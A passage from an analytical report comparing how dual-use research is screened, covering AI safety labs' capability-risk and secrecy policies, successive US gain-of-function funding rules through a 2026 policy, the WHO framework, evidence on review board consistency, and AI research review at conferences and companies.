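and this amount is the same whenever the boost happens. If capability doubles every year, for example, a 5 percent boost saves about 26 days, whether it comes ten years before a dangerous threshold or one year before. An early boost would save more time if progress were faster than exponential, a possibility that another commenter raised. The authors replied that their graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, which leaves their claim about early boosts without support.

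The same critic also doubted the claim about incentives. In the critic's alignment jobs at DeepMind and a Berkeley research centre, the main pressures ran the other way, because people felt uneasy about contributing to the danger and won respect for working on safety. The authors answered that many people who make decisions about alignment either work at AI companies or socialise with people who do. Both descriptions may be accurate for different workplaces. If so, an argument for capability work deserves more suspicion when it comes from someone whose employer sells models.

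### Harmless but useless work

Critics object that rules like these steer researchers toward work that does no harm because nobody will use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own example gives the objection some support. They filled in an X-Risk Sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which trains image classifiers on misleading pictures. The paper does well on the capabilities questions because the method lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training considerably more expensive. They also note that most image classifiers in real use do without adversarial training because of these drawbacks. When regulation is weak, reckless companies may ignore such a costly safeguard even if careful ones adopt it.

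One reply is that the rule is only meant to remove some bad projects, not to pick the best ones. Other questions on the X-Risk Sheet cover what disaster the work could help prevent, whether its results are fragile, and whether competition would discourage companies from using it. Another reply is that an expensive safety method can become cheaper once researchers have it to improve, as they are trying to do with adversarial training. Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that researchers can study plenty of important and neglected problems without advancing capabilities.

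These replies show that some useful work has few externalities, but not that there is enough of it. If controlling very powerful systems requires understanding what makes them powerful, the strict version of the rule would block some of the most important research. The lenient version would do better here if someone could measure the safety gain.

### Keep results private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment since the early 2000s, wanted to understand the basic concepts behind goal-directed AI but worried that success would also help people build it. It decided to continue the research but stop publishing most of its results. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) sets out a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which results stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decides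 to release them, usually because release would bring a specific safety benefit.

MIRI adopted the policy partly because it believed that screening ideas too early inhibits research. Its staff reported that they shied away from ideas whose effects on capability they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew the ideas would stay private. The policy let them have ideas first and judge the danger later. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI gave no comparison of what they produced in open and closed settings.

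MIRI used two analogies to explain when secrecy makes sense. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that a user knows how large the rounding errors could be. It doesn't make calculations faster. MIRI would want as many people as possible to use an alignment result like that, and secrecy would needlessly keep people from using it. The other analogy is probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Secrecy by default is useful for results of this type because their effects on capability may take years to appear. However, nobody can reliably tell the two types apart when a result is new. MIRI also recognised that the policy matters less if AGI is close, since a theoretical insight would have little time to influence how people build it.

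Conjecture, an AI safety company, adopted a more detailed system. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is concerned with one type of information hazard, information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and sorts projects into three tiers:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private:** members of named groups may know, and these can include other organisations.
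- **Public:** anyone may know.

A new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Any employee can ask for secrecy, and the coordinator who oversees the system has to justify a refusal. A project can move from secret to private only if everyone on it and the coordinator agree. It can become public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve.

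Conjecture justifies short lists of people who know a secret with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21 percent. Even if each is 99 percent reliable, the chance is 74 percent.

The policy covers code, techniques and theories that would make AI models faster to train. It also covers the fact that Conjecture is using, or is interested in, a technique that someone else has already published. This second rule is useful, though it sounds excessive, because many published techniques get little attention, and others can learn which ones to try by seeing what interests a respected laboratory.

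The policy works less well for chance conversations. In one of Conjecture's sample scenarios, an employee hears an outsider describe an idea related to a secret project and may not get another chance to talk. The employee can listen but must not discuss the project. Conjecture accepts the delay as part of the design, though it could lead two safety researchers to duplicate work or miss a flaw one of them has already found. Employees may speak freely about an idea that helps alignment and has a low chance of advancing capabilities, but Conjecture doesn't put a number on "low". The policy lists a few examples of what is dangerous, and project leaders and the coordinator have to judge everything else themselves.

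### Which policies remain in force

When MIRI announced its secrecy policy, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought the step useful if only because it would produce data on the consequences. The policy has produced very little such data. MIRI reported in a later strategy update that the research it began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020, but ambitious research often fails, and outsiders cannot examine unpublished work to see whether secrecy contributed.

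MIRI has since changed direction. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names public communication and policy change as MIRI's top priority, and an employee told a forum user, Roko, that MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, another employee wrote that MIRI had adopted its closed-by-default stance "years ago" but did not say that it had ended. The policy may therefore still apply, but to much less research.

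It is also unclear whether anyone still follows Conjecture's policy. The version on the company's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), replaces the names in the coordinator's line of succession with job titles, which suggests Conjecture meant the policy to outlast particular employees. The rules against capabilities externalities and merely plausible arguments were only ever advice, which each researcher or funder can choose whether to take.

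### What secrecy costs safety researchers

MIRI expected its policy to make it harder to recruit, collaborate, raise money and get useful criticism. Some of this seems to have happened. In the fundraiser discussion, a prospective donor complained that MIRI withheld so much work that outsiders could not judge its value. The employee replied that MIRI's failure to publish a full list of its results was not due to fear of speeding up AI.

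When safety researchers keep quiet to avoid giving others ideas, their colleagues may also miss developments that capabilities researchers discuss openly. One critic pointed to 2023, when programs such as AgentGPT, which let a language model work through a task on its own, surprised many people concerned with alignment. Some safety researchers had expected them. If those researchers kept quiet for this reason, their silence gave colleagues less time to prepare and did not prevent the programs from appearing.

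Defenders of secrecy can answer that these policies restrict only what researchers release, so anyone can still read the capabilities literature. A private tier also lets trusted organisations warn each other. Conjecture published its policy partly so that groups with similar rules could talk more freely. But this does little for a student or independent researcher outside the trusted groups. The critic still thought the policies were worth keeping on balance.

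The balance can change during a project, because withholding an idea prevents no harm once capabilities researchers have found it themselves. Under Conjecture's policy, project leaders check each quarter who has access to each secret. They could check at the same time whether anyone outside has published it.

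## Dual-use research rules in the life sciences

Biologists in the United States who take federal money must follow screening rules and can lose the money if they don't, while AI safety researchers follow such rules only by choice. The government has issued five versions of the rules for biologists since 2012. The versions differ mainly in how much a reviewer can decide by checking a list and how much the reviewer has to forecast.

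### Listed agents and listed experiments

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven "experiments of concern" that it wanted experts to review in advance. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The committee's report, known as the Fink report, defined each experiment by its result and did not limit the list to particular pathogens.

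The first government-wide policy, in 2012, was much narrower and applied only to work with 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax, the Ebola virus and highly pathogenic bird flu. A project counted as dual-use research of concern if it used one of the 15, reviewers expected it to produce one of seven listed effects, and someone could directly misapply the results to do serious and widespread harm. Federal agencies applied the policy to projects they funded. A second policy, in 2014, moved the first review to universities and other research institutions. They had a year to prepare, according to a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2014).

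The lists of agents and effects made projects quick to screen. Anyone can check in a minute whether a project uses anthrax, and two reviewers will give the same answer. Only the few projects that matched both lists required the harder judgement about misuse. But the policy missed dangerous work on any agent outside the agent list, which included no coronaviruses even though SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

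In 2017 the government added a framework for potential pandemic pathogens, meaning those likely to spread widely among people and cause severe disease. It had no list of agents. Before the Department of Health and Human Services funded a project likely to create or use a strengthened version of such a pathogen, the department's reviewers had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. This was close to an explicit estimate, but the reviewers didn't have to use numbers.

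The 2024 policy merged the two systems. NIH explained that the policy's first category covered dual-use research of concern, with a much longer list of agents than before, and its second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, a University of Minnesota guidance page for researchers, describes the order as a pause on research that could make a natural pathogen or toxin more dangerous to Americans. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Scientists often do this research to predict how a pathogen might evolve or to design vaccines.

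The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to help produce a new policy, but the policy took more than 14 months. NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy, although the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) pointed out that universities had already prepared for it. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether the older policies applied in the meantime. NIH was also suspending projects under the order, without a settled procedure for clearing research to proceed.

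### How the July 2026 policy classifies a project

The White House science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, and the government released it on July 28. The policy replaces all four earlier policies and describes itself as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by two conditions. The first is that the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

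- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
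- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

These are nearly the same seven effects as in the 2012 policy. Under that policy, an experiment with one of these effects counted as research of concern only if it also involved one of 15 agents, and even then it could go ahead under a plan for managing the risk. Now the agent can be almost anything that causes disease. The definition covers any microorganism that can harm a person, animal, plant "or other living organism", as well as microorganisms that spoil food or damage equipment.

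Read literally, that includes viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors sometimes use these viruses to treat infections, and researchers alter them to attack more strains of bacteria. Such a project changes which hosts a virus infects, so it meets the first condition even if it endangers nobody.

Most of the screening therefore depends on the second condition, which is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm product and an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. An information hazard can also count.

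A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, has the same condition about consequences, but its condition about outcomes only requires that the work be capable of producing a listed outcome. The policy explains "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of people with relevant expertise, and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Agencies may fund research in this category after a federal review. The two conditions together sort projects as follows.

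| Chance of a listed outcome | Could serious harm to society follow? | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Any | No | Allowed |
| Highly unlikely | Yes | Allowed |
| Non-trivial | Yes | Allowed only after federal review |
| Substantial, or the outcome is the aim | Yes | Prohibited |

### From the researcher's statement to the federal review

Before applying for federal money, the scientist leading a life sciences project must decide whether it belongs in the prohibited or potential category and attest to that decision in writing. The institution then attests that the decision is correct, and a designated official certifies the application under penalty of law.

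If the project may belong in either category, the researcher and a committee at the institution complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying for funding. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and the committee then write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. Two stages save work because many proposals fail on scientific grounds and never need the full assessment.

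The agency sends the assessment and the plan to a single review body that serves every federal funder. Its members are to include specialists in fields such as microbiology, clinical medicine, biosecurity, ethics and law enforcement, again with no conflicts of interest. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where feasible. Agency heads can request a 30-day review for emergencies and work critical to national security, if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks.

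The funding agency makes the final decision. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have created an independent board to approve funding as well as review it, according to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress.

Researchers also have to keep reassessing their work after they receive funding. If an unreviewed project starts to look like it could be dangerous research, they have to halt it, analyse the risks and tell the agency. If any project may have become prohibited research, they have to stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours.

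Most projects will presumably never reach the federal review body, because the researcher will attest that they belong in neither category. Funding agencies check these negative attestations, and the review body may audit up to 25 percent of them at random each year. Suppose researchers file 4,000 negative attestations, the body audits 1,000, and 10 of those are wrong. About 30 of the other 3,000 are probably wrong too. A random audit can therefore estimate how often negative attestations are wrong, as well as catch individual errors.

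However, the audit measures only one kind of error. The policy has no audit of projects that reviewers wrongly blocked, and nobody can audit a project that a researcher decided not to propose. The audit is also optional, so the review body could check far fewer than a quarter of the attestations, or none.

Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the employer. Failing to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly can bring the same penalties, so an honest mistake may be enough to incur them. The required contract terms also link compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for federal money.

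A university could lose its grants by misjudging a single project, so it has good reason to flag doubtful ones. Researchers have some reason not to, because flagging a project adds paperwork and at least several weeks of review. Some will probably avoid the problem by choosing another topic.

### Where the policy requires an estimate

The policy is written as a screening rule, but applying it requires estimating how likely an outcome is and how much harm could follow. It sets no numerical threshold for either. What counts as "non-trivial" depends on expert opinion, and the policy doesn't define a "substantial" risk.

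Suppose experts agree that an experiment has a 10 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible. A reviewer who considers a risk above 5 percent "substantial" will prohibit the experiment, while one who sets the threshold at 25 percent will send it for review. Their decisions differ only because they define "substantial" differently.

The word "could" in the second condition is just as vague. Using invented figures again, suppose the altered virus has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping the laboratory and an escape has a 5 percent chance of starting an epidemic. Combined with the 10 percent chance of the outcome, the total chance of an epidemic is 5 in a million. One reviewer may say that the project could cause an epidemic, and another may call the danger negligible. If the epidemic would kill a million people, the expected toll is five deaths, which reviewers making an explicit estimate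 would compare with the lives the research might save. The policy requires reviewers to compare risks and benefits but not to use numbers, and real estimates of these probabilities are disputed.

It is also unclear whether a large benefit can exempt a project from the ban. According to a footnote to the definition of dangerous research, some of this work will contribute to medical countermeasures (such as vaccines and drugs), and reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. If this weighing is part of the definition, a valuable enough project is not "dangerous" research and an agency may fund it, but if it applies only to potential research, the ban holds however great the benefit.

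Official descriptions of the policy seem to differ on whether a project's benefits can justify its risks. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, describes the banned research as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits", which suggests that benefits count. But NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). That sounds like a ban regardless of benefits. The difference matters most for work such as studying how a virus might come to evade a vaccine, where the same experiment produces both the dangerous outcome and the protective knowledge.

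The federal review body's task is similarly unclear. It is supposed to ensure that a potentially dangerous project doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research, which is a question of classification, but it bases its recommendation on a full risk-benefit assessment. The plan for reducing risk must include any changes needed to ensure that no dangerous research takes place, and under the definitions it can't be a plan for carrying out potentially dangerous research either. A strict reviewer could conclude that researchers must redesign the experiment until it is no longer even potentially dangerous. The review body is supposed to write its own criteria, which may resolve this ambiguity.

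ASPR says that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". One document is easier to find than four, but judging the likelihood of an outcome is more subjective than checking whether a microbe is on a list. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, in remarks carried by the Chinese news site Huxiu in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

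The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) worries mainly that the rules are too strict. ASM (2026) argued that the definitions are broad enough to stop work the country needs to respond to outbreaks, including some that scientists had done under the existing safety rules. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting such research.

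One advantage of broad wording is that it covers a newly discovered pathogen from its first day in the laboratory. Under the 2012 policy, officials would first have had to add the pathogen to the list. In Kaplow's terms, the government has moved from a rule toward a standard. This change extends coverage to dangers that nobody foresaw, but makes it harder for researchers to tell what the law requires. Guidance with many worked examples could restore some predictability.

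### Computer models, private money and foreign partners

Some parts of the policy need much less judgement. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern. The full policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a designed agent that meets either definition. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor research that combines biology with AI.

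A reviewer can easily tell whether a project includes laboratory work, and a computer model cannot infect anyone. However, a published design may help someone else make the agent, and the policy elsewhere counts this sort of information hazard as a harmful consequence. One remedy is a check when someone tries to turn a design into a physical agent. In June 2026, Nextgov reports, leaders including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. That requirement would cover customers who have no federal grant.

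The policy has a larger gap for privately funded research. Institutions that take federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous research paid for by others and report it every year, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. Institutions without federal funding can ignore the policy, though this may affect their chances of getting federal money later. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

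The rule for foreign partners is stricter and simpler, and it still uses lists, although the policy is meant to replace them with judgements of risk. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a listed country of concern, or research abroad by a listed institution or person, however harmless the project. For other countries, agencies assess whether local oversight meets US standards.

### What agencies have issued so far

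One passage of the policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, and another gives departments and agencies 180 days to issue guidance suited to their own missions. Counted from July 20, the deadlines are November 17, 2026 and January 16, 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline and repeats the policy's 90-day deadline for setting up the review body, which fell on October 18. The list of foreign entities of concern was also due within 120 days.

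By early December 2026, agencies did not appear to have published any of this guidance or the list of foreign entities, and there was no public sign of the review body. The White House has to clear every agency's plan, which may be slowing the process. In August NIH published a draft biosafety policy, described in its *Request for Comment* (2026), but the draft covers general laboratory safety and would replace a different set of guidelines.

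Projects that NIH has flagged as potential dangerous research remain paused, because the suspension under the executive order continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. The policy allows such projects after review, but they are effectively banned while there is nobody to review them. Universities also have until January to set up their own committees, so the first projects may not be approved until some time after the guidance appears.

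### The World Health Organization's framework

The global framework that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2022 leaves much more to local judgement. It is voluntary and is meant for governments, funders, universities, companies and publishers, regardless of who pays for the research. It covers laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse as well as dual-use research. Users are supposed to weigh risks against benefits, and to reconsider as a project develops, using shared principles, checklists and case studies. The framework has no list of banned experiments and, like the US policy, no numerical threshold.

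The WHO allows this flexibility because countries differ too much in their laws and resources for one system to suit them all. But two countries can follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite verdicts on the same experiment, so a researcher refused in one may be able to do the work in the other. Unlike the WHO, the US government can withhold grants from scientists in either country, and its rule on foreign oversight is partly meant to keep its money from funding research that escapes American standards.

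Detailed rules are worth writing only where many similar cases come up, so a country with few laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens may do better to have a small group of experts discuss each project. This would be hard to do in the United States, where NIH alone is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

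## What review boards catch and what they miss

A review board's accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows which of the projects it judged would have done net harm. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports interviews with eight experts about experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous to people. Seven could not name an outbreak that had definitely come from such work, while one was sure that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Four of the eight thought the work had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Researchers have therefore mostly studied what is easier to observe, such as whether reviewers agree with one another and how many projects they change.

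### How far reviewers agree

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess the same four projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. One team had made a fungus better at killing cockroaches, and another had engineered bacteria to produce psilocybin, a psychedelic drug. Participants read four to eight pages about each project they assessed, answered questions adapted from the US government's guide for review committees, and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5.

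Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project, and on some projects their ratings covered four of the five levels. Their recommendations for the teams ranged from extra training to stopping the project. Experience does not seem to produce a shared standard. The experts' estimates of how much current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 percent, and varied more than the students' estimates.

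The study tested individuals, whereas real boards discuss a case before deciding. But discussion can lead members of a board to agree without making different boards more consistent with each other. Suppose 40 percent of qualified reviewers would restrict a certain project, and each institution picks five reviewers at random and follows the majority of their initial views. Two institutions would reach different verdicts about 43 percent of the time, only slightly less often than two reviewers working alone (48 percent).

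Boards that protect human research subjects also differ, though less. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one healthcare study through the boards of 14 institutions. Twelve boards reviewed it through a quick procedure and two at a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent from participants.

Institutions also differ in which projects they review at all. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who work in biosafety and biosecurity, 520 of them in the United States. When asked whether their workplace did research covered by the dual-use policy, 50 of the 407 who answered said they did not know. About half of the academic respondents said their institution also reviewed experiments that the policy did not cover, compared with 28 percent of those in commercial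 organisations. An experiment outside the policy could therefore be reviewed at one institution and not at another.

Vague rules make this worse. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day discussion among 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists about how to apply the 2024 US policy, which the government later withdrew. They supported its aims but complained of undefined terms and missing guidance. One participant worried that two institutions would apply the same rules differently. The organisers invited participants through professional networks, so the group may not be typical.

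### How many projects review has changed

Federal review has formally changed very few projects. From late 2017 to mid-2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved agents on the dual-use list, according to GAO. For those that counted as research of concern, agencies reported their risk assessments to the White House but not to the public. The separate review of enhanced pandemic pathogens, which began in 2017, had received four projects by July 2025. Three became acceptable for funding after researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding.

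Four is far fewer than the 21 projects that NIH identified when the government paused funding for risky work on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014, according to GAO's *High-Risk Research* (2023). The later rule may have discouraged researchers from proposing such work. Some projects also weren't counted because researchers removed the risky part, which NIH's infectious disease institute allows as an alternative to sending the proposal up for review.

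Another explanation is that NIH failed to refer some projects to the department's reviewers when it should have. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, says this happened with NIH-funded experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Even when the reviewers did see a project, their recommendation did not bind the agency funding it.

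Outside the US government, the record is even thinner. Major British funders began reviewing grant applications for possible misuse in 2005, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* found little public explanation of how anyone did this. Journals are the last chance to catch a dangerous paper, but few used to look for one. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life sciences journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7 percent had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual-use", and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

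### Bird flu and horsepox

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The Fink report had listed this type of experiment seven years earlier, but NIH funded the work without a federal review of how others might misuse it. People raised concerns only when the teams tried to publish. In December 2011 a federal advisory board recommended that journals leave out key details, then reversed that recommendation the following March after seeing revised papers. The viruses already existed by then, so reviewers could only decide who would read about them.

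The horsepox case involved a different failure. A University of Alberta team led by David Evans rebuilt this apparently extinct relative of smallpox from DNA fragments ordered from a commercial supplier, and published the method in *PLOS ONE* in 2018. A drug company paid for the work, hoping to make a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the method would help someone rebuild smallpox. The smallpox virus was on the US list of 15 agents, but horsepox was not, and the US policy would not have covered privately funded work in Canada in any case. The journal's committee for dual-use papers reviewed the paper and allowed it.

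Both cases are failures of review because nobody with the power to stop the work weighed its potential for misuse before it began. Neither is a proven false clearance, since neither has led to a known outbreak, and some scientists value the bird flu studies for showing which mutations to watch for in nature. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends both cases as training material for committees.

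The funding gap that let the horsepox work through remains open. A 2022 study at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus, and university officials said federal rules did not apply because the study had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

### The projects paused in 2025

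In July 2025 NIH suspended about 40 projects under the executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research, and they remain paused. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Officials had flagged 12 of these under the part of the order about making an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it.

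Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. It spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden dangerous outbreak, according to Huxiu's translation of a *Science* report. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens directly. If these projects were as safe as their defenders say, suspending them was a false block. Treatment Action Group has an interest in the outcome, but Britschgi reports that even critics of gain-of-function research thought the list included bacterial and fungal work that posed little risk to the public.

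Those critics were also angry about what the list left out. It contained almost no research on viruses, and Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, said it omitted dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu that met the order's definition. He accused the NIH staff who oversee virology grants of deliberately failing to report them. If he is right, the same screening produced many false clearances as well as many false blocks.

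In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might fall under the order to pause dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research, then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says that this put nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies back on the list, though NIH reviewers had considered them safe.

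Memoli's order stopped staff from taking a project off the list, but they could still choose not to list it in the first place. The order could therefore add false blocks without correcting false clearances of projects that nobody had reported. It would have been better to have someone other than the staff search the virology grants, and to let reviewers clear the tuberculosis projects in writing, with reasons that others could check.

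### How institutions review AI research

No government runs a comparable review of AI research projects. Conferences, universities and companies have created their own procedures, but few of these procedures address whether a safety project speeds up progress in AI capabilities.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harms. Technical reviewers could refer a paper to ethics reviewers. The programme chairs later reported that 13 of more than 9,000 submissions received an ethics review and 4 were rejected on ethical grounds. In 2021 the conference replaced the statement with a checklist whose items include whether the paper discusses negative effects on society.

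The OpenAI paper on RLHF, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, warned that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse. That is a sensible answer to the NeurIPS checklist's question about social harm, but the checklist had no question about whether the method would make language models useful enough to hasten the development of more powerful ones. A company may also already be using a method by the time the paper reaches a conference, in which case rejecting the paper would achieve little.

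Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review happens earlier, and researchers must complete it before they receive their grant money. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and say how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines responds, sometimes over several rounds. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) evaluates the first year of this process in a large AI grant programme. All the researchers who answered the survey were willing to use the process again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project.

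These results are encouraging but weak. The sample was small, so the true share of influenced projects could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. The researchers described their own behaviour, and there was no comparison group. A project could also be influenced without becoming safer. The issues the panel raised most often were harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, dual use and unrepresentative data. A discussion of dual use could include capabilities externalities, but applicants do not have to estimate them.

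AI companies can ask about capability more directly because they control what their employees publish. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it generally does not publish its capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress. That policy is simple to apply to a paper meant to improve a model, but it doesn't settle whether to publish a safety paper that has the same effect. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, mainly over fears of misuse.

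Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and was holding back "strategic" generative AI papers for six months. A reviewer trying to avoid helping competitors will often block the same papers as one trying to avoid speeding up AI in general. But the reviewer concerned with competitors has no reason to stop the company from using the result itself, and may also block a safety method that rivals ought to adopt.

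Outside evaluators have recently gained more access to AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. Assessors inside a company could find out whether it had used a safety result to build a stronger model, which conference reviewers cannot see, but neither company appears to have given them that task.

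| Procedure | When it applies | Does it ask whether safety work speeds up capability? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ethics review | After the research | No, it asks about harm to society |
| Stanford's review | Before the grant is released | Not directly, though dual use may come up |
| Anthropic's publication policy | Before publication | Yes for capabilities research, unclear for safety research |
| DeepMind's publication vetting | Before publication | Indirectly, through concern about competitors |
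| Embedded assessors | During a company's work | They could, but it does not appear to be part of their task |

The X-Risk Sheet asks the question outright, but authors fill it in only if they choose to.

### Why rules fail in predictable ways

A list contains only the dangers someone has already thought of. A separate group of experts had judged the four iGEM projects risky enough to deserve a review, but the US lists would not have required one for any of them. The cockroach fungus team helped the fungus evade the insect's immune system, and someone could apply similar methods to other pathogens. The team added a genetic kill switch to limit the fungus's spread but did not address misuse. iGEM considered the project a near miss and introduced new policies on gain-of-function work in 2019.

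The US government's remedy in 2026 was to replace the list with a test of possible consequences, which relies on the kind of judgement about which Greene's experts disagreed widely. Marc Lipsitch, in the English report excerpted by SEJ, considers it possible that the policy will be "too permissive" or "too restrictive". It could be both if some institutions read it narrowly and others broadly.

Rules also depend on researchers to classify their own work. Researchers know their projects best, but they want those projects to go ahead, and even an honest researcher may not know what an experiment will produce. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, points out in Huxiu's translation that people do experiments because of this uncertainty. Better tools could help researchers judge their work, such as *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a web-based questionnaire for assessing a project's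 potential for misuse. Someone else could also check their classification, as happens under the 2026 policy, though researchers still make the first judgement.

When a rule attaches heavy consequences to a category, people try to keep their work out of it. One influenza proposal passed the 2017 pandemic-pathogen review on condition that the researchers take extra precautions. GAO reports that NIH then funded a revised version that used other methods and no longer fell into the category. The rule worked as intended if the new methods were safer. But a team could also avoid review by changing only its description of an experiment, which would leave the danger unchanged. AI researchers could do this easily, for example by presenting a general improvement in a model's reasoning as work on reliability.

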